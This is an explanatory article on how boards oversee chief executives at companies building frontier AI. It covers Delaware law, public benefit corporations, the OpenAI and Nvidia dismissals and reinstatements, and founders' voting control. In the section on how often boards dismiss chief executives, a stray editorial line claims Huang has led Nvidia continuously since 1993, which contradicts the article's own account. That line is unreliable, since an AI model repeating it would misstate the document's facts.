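# Boards, chief executives and public accountability in companies that build frontier AI

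## What a corporate board does and to whom it answers

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. There are only a few, and the best known (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) are US corporations or parts of one. Every such corporation has a board of directors, which legally directs the company and appoints, oversees and can dismiss its chief executive. The board is normally the only body inside the company with formal power to overrule the chief executive on how long to test a model and whether to release it. That power may be limited in practice. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back in the job within days.

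State law sets most of a board's powers. Delaware's law matters most because most large US companies incorporate there, as Anthropic noted when it announced its governance structure.

### The chain of authority

Stockholders elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive hires everyone else and runs the firm. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board, not the stockholders, manages the business or directs those who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Lawyers call this principle director primacy. Even someone who owns most of the shares has to act through the board. The legal commentary *Chancery invalidates attempt of majority stockholder to appoint officers* (2015) covers a majority owner who tried to appoint officers directly and lost in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court.

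Holders of most of the voting shares can remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause, but there are two large exceptions. First, if a company staggers its board into groups whose terms end in different years, stockholders can by default remove a director only for cause. With three equal groups, it takes two annual elections to win a majority of the seats. Second, if the charter gives one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, only that class can remove those directors without cause. The trust that elects a majority of Anthropic's board holds such stock.

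A board can dismiss a chief executive without a stockholder vote. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a guide for general readers, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's ordinary business decisions. By default, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, three directors can therefore dismiss the chief executive if only four attend the meeting.

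### Accountability at each link

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article about European Union institutions, defines accountability in a way an observer can check. An actor is accountable to a forum if the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences, including informal ones such as a ruined reputation. People also use the word more loosely to cover openness, fairness and good intentions. Transparency alone does not meet Bovens's definition, because nobody in particular has to examine what is disclosed. Consultation does not meet it either, because asking people's views beforehand gives them no means of judging the result.

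The chief executive's relationship with the board easily meets Bovens's definition of accountability, because directors can demand reports, question the answers and dismiss the chief executive. The board's accountability to stockholders is weaker. Directors account for themselves only occasionally, at annual meetings and in company filings, and stockholders can respond by voting a director out, suing or selling their shares, but they cannot reverse a single decision they dislike. Under the same definition, a developer that publishes a safety report has been transparent, but it has accounted to somebody only if a reader of the report can question the company and bring about some consequence.

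### The agency problem

People higher up the chain often can't see what the people below them are doing, though all of this assumes they can. A typical stockholder owns a tiny fraction of a large company, and studying its management would cost her more than her share of any improvement. The chief executive knows the business from the inside and has interests of his own, including his pay, his reputation and keeping the job.

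Someone who acts for another person, with better information and somewhat different interests, will not always do what that person would want. Economists call this the agency problem. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described the corporate version in their 1932 book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. As ownership scattered among many small stockholders, control passed to managers who owned little of the companies they ran. In their 1976 article *Theory of the Firm*, Michael Jensen and William Meckling analyzed the problem as a set of costs, which include the money owners spend on watching managers, the money managers spend on reassuring owners, and the value that is lost despite both.

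A board is supposed to reduce those costs by monitoring managers on everyone's behalf. But the legal practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes directors as themselves agents for the stockholders who entrusted them with capital, so the board adds a second agency relationship to the one it monitors. Most directors also work part-time and learn much of what they know from the managers they oversee. The Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. This rule is sensible for accounts and sales forecasts, but it also means that a director who asks whether a new model is dangerous can usually rely on its developers' answer.

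### Care, loyalty and the courts' deference

The law addresses the agency problem mainly through fiduciary duty, a director's legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and those it serves. Care means making informed decisions. Directors must gather the material information reasonably available to them and, as the State of Delaware explains, read critically what management gives them. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation and keeping one's own interests out of it. A loyal director may not have the company break the law for profit, and must make a good-faith effort to see that it has compliance policies and that senior managers follow them. Directors who fail to make that effort can face oversight claims, which are lawsuits alleging that they failed in bad faith to monitor a central risk.

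Courts rarely find that a director has breached these duties. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook explained why in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, a Court of Chancery ruling of July 2026. Delaware law separates the standard of conduct, or what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, or the test a court applies afterwards. The usual test is the business judgment rule. If most of the directors had no conflicting interest, and they acted with due care and in good faith, the court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turned out badly. Directors fail to meet the standard of due care only if they are grossly negligent, which Cook described as akin to recklessness. A company's charter can also exempt directors from paying damages for breaches of care, but not for breaches of loyalty.

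Courts review a board's decisions more closely in two situations. When a board sells control of the company, courts ask whether the directors acted reasonably. When most of the board has a conflict of interest, the directors generally have to show that the deal was entirely fair.

The case for so much deference is that stockholders want directors to take risks, and that directors who feared a lawsuit after every failure would take too few. This seems right for stockholders, who chose to invest and who share in the gains. The argument is much weaker for people who bear the risk without investing or sharing in the gains, and the rule makes no adjustment for them.

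Cook wrote that directors of an ordinary corporation must treat the stockholders' interest as the end and may consider anyone else only as a means to it. Anthropic called the wider question of whether directors may put other people's interests first "the subject of a rich debate". In practice, the business judgment rule makes the distinction between ends and means less clear. A board that delays a risky model can argue that a disaster would ruin the company, and a court would very likely accept that. The rule equally protects a board that releases the model early to keep up with a rival. But an ordinary board cannot safely announce that it is giving up stockholder value, in the long run as well as the short, for the good of everyone else.

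### Independent directors and committees

An independent director is not an employee of the company and has no material tie to it beyond the board seat. Boards include such directors because a chief executive's subordinates can hardly be expected to judge or fire their boss. An independent director may still lack relevant expertise or be close to whoever offered them the seat. Under the Delaware Code, if someone with a stake in a deal nominated or voted for a director, that is not by itself evidence that the director lacks impartiality about the deal. If a listed company's board finds one of its own members independent under stock exchange rules, courts also apply a stronger presumption that the director is impartial.

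Committees let a few directors do work that the full board lacks the time or neutrality to do. They usually handle auditing the accounts, setting executives' pay and nominating new directors. A committee may have as few as one member, and the board can give it nearly all of the board's powers, except those over the bylaws and most matters that need a stockholder vote. So a board could give a committee the authority to halt a product without doing anything legally unusual. When some directors have a conflict of interest, the board can hand the decision to a special committee of directors who have none.

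### Controlled companies, public benefit corporations and nonprofit parents

Few frontier developers fit the ordinary pattern. Three variations recur among them, and a single company can combine them.

A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder or group controls most of the votes for directors. It may skip some stock exchange rules on board independence. Delaware's category of "controlling stockholder" is wider. It can include a person with only a third of the votes who also has managerial authority over the business, if the two together amount to majority control. Directors still owe the same duties to the corporation and all its stockholders, but the controller alone can replace them. When the controller is also the chief executive, the board supervises the person who chooses its members. Delaware law has special rules for transactions in which a controller gets a benefit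 that other stockholders don't share. In most of these, the directors and the controller are protected if an impartial committee or impartial stockholders approve, or if the terms are fair. A decision to release a model too soon would not ordinarily be such a transaction.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. PBC status does not change who can remove directors, because the rest of corporate law, including the stockholders' vote, still applies. Under the PBC chapter of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, directors owe no duty to the people whose interests they weigh. The company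 must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws require publication. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

*Drakes Landing* shows how little the balancing duty constrains directors. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was about to breach a loan condition in January 2025 because it was short of cash. Two of its lenders, who already owned about a quarter of the stock, offered new money on terms that would let them convert old debt into shares and raise their stake to nearly 85 percent. A special committee of three impartial directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for better offers and accepted the deal. No stockholder vote was held,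 although, according to the complaint, investors holding more than half of the stock had written to object and ask for one.

Investors with nearly 30 percent sued, and Cook dismissed the case. He held that directors of a PBC, unlike those of an ordinary corporation, have no duty to get the best price for stockholders when they sell control. He then applied a statutory safe harbor that protects a PBC director's balancing decision if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The plaintiffs had complained only that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, which concerned just one of the three interests the directors had to balance.

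The PBC form dates from 2013, and this was the first ruling on what its directors owe, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. They concluded that a PBC board should have significant protection and flexibility if its decisions are informed and disinterested. Simmerman was among the lawyers who helped Anthropic design its trust. One dismissal, in a case where the plaintiffs conceded a good deal, doesn't settle how a court would treat a board that ignored its public purpose outright. Still, Anthropic says the form gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh the public interest, which seems closer to how the law works in practice than the statute's "must".

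A nonprofit parent is a nonprofit organization that controls a business, as OpenAI's foundation does. It has no stockholders, and its directors serve the purpose in its charter. Under Delaware's default rules, the organization's members, if it has any, can elect and remove those directors. Many charities have no voting members, so the sitting directors choose their own successors, and a state attorney general is the main outside check. The directors of the business answer to the parent to the extent that it holds the votes. This structure takes away the profit motive at the top, along with the stockholders who could normally remove the directors.

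### People outside the chain

A company's stakeholders are everyone its conduct materially affects, whether or not they own shares. Anthropic pointed out that customers, workers and suppliers can demand prices and terms that reflect what a deal costs them, while the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot charge it for harm. By default, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so someone who is injured by an AI system but owns no stock has no place in this chain of accountability.

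Someone to whom the board does not answer has to rely on checks from outside the company. A regulator can demand explanations and impose fines if a legislature has given it the power. An injured person can sue for damages, but only after the harm has happened, and must prove that the company is liable. Customers and staff can hurt the company by leaving, but that is little help to a bystander who is neither.

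A company can also give power over its board to a mission guardian, a person or body without a profit stake that can choose directors or override investors to protect the company's stated mission. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are the main examples among frontier developers. A guardian can impose consequences on directors for the public's sake, but the public ordinarily cannot elect or dismiss the guardian.

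## How OpenAI and Nvidia lost and reinstated their chief executives

Two boards at the center of the AI industry have each parted with a chief executive and reinstated him within two weeks. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to his return four days later. The directors of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that frontier developers use to train their models, accepted the resignation of co-founder Jensen Huang on 11 November 2026 and voted to reinstate him on 22 November. No court or stockholder vote overturned either decision. Both boards could legally have refused to reverse course, so the cases are good evidence of how much control the power to dismiss a chief executive gives a board in practice.

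### OpenAI's five days

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's six directors chose their own successors. Altman worked at the company, as did Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University policy center. Investors had no votes, and even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

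On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. They told Altman by video call around midday, and Microsoft learned of it only minutes before the public. In its announcement, the board said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned from the company that night.

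On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal stemmed from a breakdown in communication, not from malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Staff and investors still had no facts with which to judge the serious accusation against Altman. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and on Sunday he was back at the office negotiating. The directors instead hired a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

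On Monday 20 November, staff circulated a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Over 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The board now had four members, so the three outsiders could still outvote him.

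Late on Tuesday, Altman and the board agreed that he would return as chief executive under a new initial board of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman did not immediately regain his seat, and he accepted an investigation into the events. He formally resumed the job on 29 November, when OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer's seat on the board.

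### The WilmerHale review and later testimony

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. The firm found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, without completing a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI released the summary.

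The finding that his conduct did not mandate removal is weaker than it sounds, because a board can dismiss a chief executive if it judges that the company would be better off. The criticisms of the process are more damaging, but they come from a summary the company published after reinstating him, and outsiders can't check it against the evidence.

Toner said on the *TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor responded by citing the review.

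In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his material came from Murati, and he had not checked some of it with the people involved. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Messages disclosed in the same case in 2026 include exchanges among Microsoft's executives about who should sit on OpenAI's new board, so Microsoft was helping to vet the directors even though it had no vote.

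Whether safety played a part remains disputed. According to WilmerHale's summary, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Keach Hagey reported in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, that he had wrongly told Murati that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Murati gave a similar account in testimony for the 2026 trial. Both accounts could be true, because directors can lose trust in what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews without concluding that any product is dangerous. That loss of trust is still a safety problem for a board that oversees dangerous models.

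### Nvidia's eleven days

Nvidia's board was much more conventional. The company has one class of stock with one vote per share, and stockholders elect the directors every year. Huang held less than 4 percent of the stock, too little to control a vote, but some directors had known him for a very long time. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026), three of the ten first joined in 1993, the year he co-founded the company, and a fourth joined in 1997.

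On 8 November 2026 Nvidia's board opened an investigation into news reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. The reports concerned his relationship with a former executive of a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The Justice Department is investigating whether the Singapore company smuggled chips to China, which the company denies. Huang later testified that he never believed she was a spy. He also acknowledged a relationship with a senior Nvidia executive.

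The directors accepted Jensen Huang's resignation on Wednesday 11 November. Nvidia announced it the next day without giving a reason, named its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive, and made Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, its first board chair. The shares fell nearly 12 percent in early trading. The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026) put the loss since the previous Friday at as much as 19 percent, or more than $855 billion. Some of that loss came before the resignation, so the scandal itself must account for part of it.

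The government was divided at first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for a wholesale cleaning at Nvidia on Sunday 15 November, but President Donald Trump backed Huang's return the next day, according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Rejects Jensen Huang's Offer To Return As CEO* (2026). Meanwhile, Huang's supporters gathered signatures for an open letter. On Tuesday 17 November, Huang wrote that he had made serious mistakes and would be honored to return if the board thought it best.

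Jones turned Huang down within hours. On the quarterly earnings call, he told investors that Huang had resigned after disclosing personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, according to NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). The board had unanimously accepted his resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". PTI's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* adds that the board had hired a search firm and set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Kress reported that quarterly sales had doubled to $115.8 billion.

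That position lasted five days. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*, which relies on unnamed officials and others close to the talks, gives the fullest account of those days. By the end of the week, the board had privately signaled to the White House that it was serious about bringing Huang back. On Friday 20 November, Trump told advisers that he wanted Huang reinstated. Over the weekend, he and Vice President JD Vance spoke repeatedly with Huang, the directors and their lawyers. The administration told directors that Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation and that it would not consider his return a problem. Directors wanted to know what Trump would say publicly and wanted the attorney general himself to confirm Huang's legal position.

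Huang testified that Vance had telephoned him with the offer of assurances and that he had told the board about it, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). He met the directors for hours on Sunday 22 November, and they voted that day. The board announced on Monday that the vote was unanimous and that it was "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor and ability to lead Nvidia", as quoted in CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026). The board also cited input from senior levels of the US government.

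Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (WFTV, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The news site Semafor reported that he had dialed into a board meeting (cited in The Straits Times, *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers*). Trump declined to confirm that but said he was "represented at the board" (The Straits Times, *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board to ease concerns*). Huang denies that Trump pressured the directors.

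### After the reinstatement

The board kept its investigation open and Jones stayed on as chair. It also promised a chief compliance officer who would report to the directors' nominating and governance committee, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*. A week later the plan had changed, and the officer would report to Huang as well as to the board, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The company was investigating Huang at the time, and a compliance officer who reports partly to the chief executive is in a worse position to investigate him.

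Huang testified to House committees for nearly 12 hours on 1 December and to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He told senators that he had not volunteered his relationships to the board, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). The next day Nvidia notified the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that its quarterly report would be late because it had found material weaknesses in its financial controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a major accounting error could go unnoticed. In the filing, quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"*, Nvidia attributed the weaknesses partly to senior managers who "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported relationships as company policy required.

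Less than two weeks after the directors said they were satisfied with Huang's candor, Nvidia told its regulator that senior management had concealed things it had a duty to disclose. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since the first concerned what Huang told directors in their November meetings. But the board reinstated him before its lawyers had finished investigating what he had failed to report, whether he had broken the law or company policy, and whether customers had diverted chips.

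Nvidia said it had found no errors in its published accounts. It expected to file the late report by 9 December, and Huang was due before the House Intelligence Committee in a closed session on 10 December, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly SEC Filing, Flags Material Control Weaknesses*. The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* shows that the experts Reuters consulted disagreed about his prospects. John Busenbark, a business professor at Notre Dame, thought the board would most likely dismiss him after all. Bill Birmingham, an investment researcher, saw very little chance of that before the investigators reported their findings. Stockholders will vote on the directors in June.

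### What changed the directors' minds

OpenAI's staff held no board seats, but with Microsoft's help they forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman by threatening to resign. Investors could not vote the directors out, and the company had no public share price to fall, but a mass resignation would have left the nonprofit in control of very little. Microsoft's promise of jobs made the threat believable, because employees could leave together, keep their leader and continue the same work. Without that promise, each employee would have had to resign without knowing whether the others would follow.

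The staff campaign explains much less about the reinstatement at Nvidia than at OpenAI. By early on 18 November in India, within hours of Jones's refusal, the open letter had about 198,000 signatures, including some 10,000 from people who said they worked at Nvidia. When Observer covered the reinstatement, the count was just over 200,000, still including about 10,000 employees. So the directors had already faced nearly all of this pressure when they refused. Unlike OpenAI's staff, the signatories also had no rival employer offering to hire them all.

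The share price and the level of government pressure did change. Trump called the market's fall that week one of his likely reasons for acting, and he later said that directors were easy to convince once the stock started dropping. The CBS account is consistent with this: directors were already interested before the weekend's calls but wanted cover on national security, which the White House supplied. The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* treats the president's role as decisive, ahead of that of shareholders and staff. That may be right about the timing, but his influence is hard to separate from the effect of the share price, since the fall gave both him and the board a reason to act. The president also has an incentive to exaggerate his influence, while Huang and the directors have one to play it down.

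Nvidia's directors had good reason to care what the president wanted, even without an order or a threat from him. The company depends on the federal government for permission to sell advanced chips abroad, and the Justice Department was investigating one of its customers. John Coffee, a corporate law professor at Columbia, thought the board was being run "out of the hip pocket of the White House". His claim goes further than the evidence, because the same directors had publicly refused Huang a day after Trump endorsed him.

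### Were the boards correcting a mistake?

A more charitable reading is that both boards acted hastily, saw that they were wrong and reversed their decisions. Boards ought to be able to do that. If so, the directors probably learned something between the removal and the reinstatement that was relevant to their original reason for removing the chief executive.

Between dismissing Altman and reinstating him five days later, OpenAI's directors apparently learned nothing new about his candor, but they saw that they had badly misjudged the consequences of dismissing him. The review supports the view that they mishandled the process, and Sutskever testified in his deposition that some of the evidence was secondhand. Some critics took the episode as proof that directors without a financial stake have too much power. But the reinstatement looks more like a defeat for the directors than a change of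 mind. The investigation that might have shown the dismissal to be mistaken began only after Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats in the settlement.

The charitable reading is more plausible at Nvidia, where the directors did receive new information. If they had feared that Huang was a security risk or about to face charges, the government's assurances were relevant, and a careful board would have asked for them. But Jones had given a different reason for the resignation, personal conduct that broke the company's code, and no assurance from the White House could settle that. The assurances may also have been based on little investigation. A lawmaker who questioned Huang said Huang had testified that federal investigators had not interviewed anyone at Nvidia, according to AP's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry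 as livid lawmakers demand answers*. The administration did have the director of national intelligence review the information US agencies held, so it wasn't relying on Huang's word alone.

Parting with Huang may well have been a mistake for stockholders, if the share price is any guide, but that doesn't mean the board's reasons were wrong. A director can believe both that a chief executive broke the rules and that the company needs him. If both are true, taking him back might even be the right decision, but every later chief executive will learn from it how much misconduct the company will tolerate.

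### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Reversed dismissals are weak evidence of how boards usually behave, since dismissals that hold attract far less attention. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) found that boards of large US companies forced out only about 2 percent of chief executives a year. At a constant rate, a chief executive would have roughly an 18 percent chance of being forced out over ten years in the job.

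Taylor examined whether such a low rate was good for stockholders. He built a model in which a board gradually learns a chief executive's ability from the company's profits and compares it with the probable ability of a replacement. To reproduce the observed rate, he had to assume that the average board behaved as if replacing its chief executive cost stockholders at least $200 million. He concluded that most of this figure reflected entrenchment, meaning that directors avoided dismissal because they found it personally unpleasant or risky, rather than a real cost to stockholders. In the model, removing this reluctance would raise stockholder value by about 3 percent.

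Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen, in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021), found boards to be more active than that. Because companies seldom admit to firing a chief executive, they didn't sort departures into forced and voluntary. They used the departure rate under good performance as a baseline and attributed the additional departures under worse performance to that performance. They estimated that 38 to 55 percent of all departures would not have happened had performance been good. Many apparently voluntary exits must therefore involve some pressure.

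I left Nvidia out because, as far as I know, Jensen Huang has been its chief executive continuously since 1993. The section title needs correcting too.

Neither study fits Altman or Huang very well, because both papers are mainly about boards that lose patience with poor results, and Altman and Huang ran companies that were growing very fast. Directors had doubts about the two men's conduct, and the better a company is doing, the more its board has to give up to act on such doubts.

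### When a threat to dismiss is credible

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a board believes that keeping its chief executive carries a probability *p* of some serious harm, which would destroy a share *H* of the company's value. Replacing him would cost a share *C*, through lost talent, delay and a possibly worse successor. If the board cares only about stockholders and the dismissal will certainly hold, it should dismiss him when

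*p* × *H* > *C*.

Nvidia's share price gives a rough estimate of *C*. On 23 November the shares rose 31 percent, from about $126 to $165.05, so they had been worth about 24 percent less without Huang than with him. Adjusting for the Nasdaq's 6.5 percent rise that day lowers the estimate to about 19 percent. If keeping Huang risked a scandal that would halve the company's value, a board that trusted these prices should have let him go only if it put the chance of that scandal above 38 percent on the lower estimate or 48 percent on the higher, and few directors would put it that high for anyone.

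The estimate is crude, because the rise also reflected relief that the government had vouched for Huang, and possibly that the uncertainty was over. By 4 December, about two-thirds of the one-day gain had gone. The shares closed that day at $138.81, according to AskTraders' *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report as CEO Probe Exposes Weak Controls*, though chip stocks in general also fell sharply. Share price moves during a panic may mostly reflect the panic, which makes them a poor way for a board to judge its chief executive's value.

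The dismissal might also fail. Let *s* be the probability that it holds, and *T* the value lost in the turmoil if it doesn't. The board gains by acting only if

*s* × (*p* × *H* − *C*) > (1 − *s*) × *T*.

In this invented example, the company has a 20 percent chance of losing half its value, so *p* × *H* is 10 percent, and a failed attempt costs 2 percent.

| Cost of replacing the chief executive (*C*) | Gain if the dismissal holds | Lowest chance of holding (*s*) at which the board should act |
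|---|---|---|
| 4% of company value | 6% | 25% |
| 7% | 3% | 40% |
| 9% | 1% | 67% |
| 10% or more | none | never |

A chief executive who can do this arithmetic knows when a threat is empty. He can also change the numbers, intentionally or not. Huang has about 60 direct reports and no named successor, and he defended this to Congress by saying he brings "something special to the company". That may be true, and it also makes *C* larger. Powerful friends outside the company make *s* smaller. Directors can counter these effects by preparing a successor early, recording their reasons and winning over the people whose support they will need. OpenAI's board appointed two interim chief executives in three days and gave its largest investor almost no notice.

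The sum should also include Taylor's entrenchment cost, which is the directors' personal loss from dismissing a chief executive. They may lose friends, their reputations or their seats, so they hold back in cases where stockholders would want a dismissal. Nvidia's directors may now face personal losses whether they dismiss Huang or keep him, because keeping him has exposed them to talk of subpoenas from Congress and to skeptical pension funds.

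For a frontier developer, much of *H* may fall on people who own no stock, and an ordinary board has little reason to count that part. OpenAI's directors were supposed to count it because they served a charter written for humanity's benefit, which should have made their threat to dismiss more credible. But the formula assumes that the danger ends when the chief executive leaves, and the directors had no way to stop Altman from building the same models elsewhere. Microsoft was offering him and nearly all of his staff a place to continue the work under a board that had no obligation to OpenAI's mission. If only a fifth of the danger would have ended with his departure, the 10 percent benefit in the example shrinks to 2 percent, and dismissal is no longer worthwhile even in the first row of the table.

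## How voting shares let founders choose their own board

Nvidia's directors could turn Jensen Huang down, at least for five days, because he owned too little stock to threaten their seats. Meta's directors don't have that freedom, because Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, chief executive and chairman, controls 60.8 percent of the votes while owning about 13.5 percent of the company. He could replace every director who voted to dismiss him, so the chance that a dismissal would hold in the calculation above is close to zero.

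He controls a larger share of the votes than of the stock because the company has dual-class shares, meaning two or more classes of stock with different votes per share. The founders of Google and the founder of SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, have the same kind of power. So founders can choose the board at three of the five best-known frontier developers.

### The arithmetic of supervoting shares

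Suppose a founder owns a fraction *c* of a company's shares. Each of those shares carries *k* votes, and everyone else's shares carry one. The founder then casts *kc* votes for every 1 − *c* votes that the others cast, and the founder's fraction of the total is

*kc* / (*kc* + 1 − *c*).

The founder has more than half of the votes when *kc* is greater than 1 − *c*, or equivalently when *c* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With one vote per share, the founder needs more than half of the equity. With ten votes per share, as at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, the founder needs just over 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. At that ratio, a founder with 5 percent of the equity gets 34 percent of the votes, and one with 20 percent gets 71 percent.

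Zuckerberg's 13.5 percent of the shares gives him 61 percent of the votes by this formula. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a company sends stockholders before its annual meeting, gives almost the same figure. He could sell nearly a third of his shares and keep half of the votes, assuming the shares he sold became ordinary one-vote stock, as supervoting shares usually do when sold.

A company can lower the threshold further by issuing shares with no votes. If a fraction *n* of the equity is non-voting, a founder with ten votes per share needs only (1 − *n*)/11 of the total equity for a majority of votes. Roughly 45 percent of the shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, are non-voting Class C shares, which lowers the threshold to about 5 percent. Each time Alphabet pays employees or buys a company with Class C stock, its founders' economic stake shrinks without reducing their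 votes. Anthropic reached a similar result with a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

### Who can replace the board

Meta's directors stand for election every year. Because their terms are not staggered, Delaware law also lets Zuckerberg remove any of them between elections without giving a reason.

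Meta is a controlled company under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors, a compensation committee or an independent process for nominating directors. Meta has all three anyway, and it classes 11 of its 12 directors as independent. This is not entirely voluntary, because a Federal Trade Commission privacy order sets separate independence requirements for the members of two board committees.

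The board itself judges whether a director's tie to the company is material. Meta's board found Hock Tan independent even though Broadcom, the chip company he runs, received about $2.3 billion from Meta in 2025. Tan left the board in May 2026. An independent director may also lack the support of outside stockholders. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, won re-election the same month with 82.7 percent of the votes, but he would have had 44.6 percent without Zuckerberg's shares. He had missed more than a quarter of his board and committee meetings in 2025, which may explain some of the opposition.

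Giving every share one vote would not by itself have unseated Elkann. Meta elects directors by plurality, so the twelve nominees with the most votes win and withheld votes have no effect. Because there were only twelve nominees, each needed just one vote in favor. To replace him, outside stockholders would have had to nominate a rival and win, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to prevent that.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold 52.7 percent of the votes at Alphabet, and neither has a majority alone. All of the company's ten-vote shares combined carry 58.83 percent, according to a prospectus supplement (Alphabet, 2026). The founders can replace the board if they agree, but if they disagree, each needs support from other stockholders. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director needs a majority of the voting power present, and the board expects anyone who falls short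 to offer to resign. Alphabet can use Nasdaq's exemptions only if Page and Brin publicly declare that they act together, because the exemptions require one holder, or a group that has made such a declaration, to have most of the votes.

Page and Brin also sit on the board but no longer run the company. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the other eight nominees included the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the chair, John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University. Pichai's position is quite unlike Zuckerberg's because other people control the votes and could have him dismissed. Alphabet's board is therefore probably a better check on its chief executive than Meta's is, but no better a check on the founders.

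Of the three companies, SpaceX gives its founder the most control. Elon Musk is its chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its June listing, put his voting power at about 82.3 percent if the underwriters bought all the extra shares on offer. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirmed that they did.

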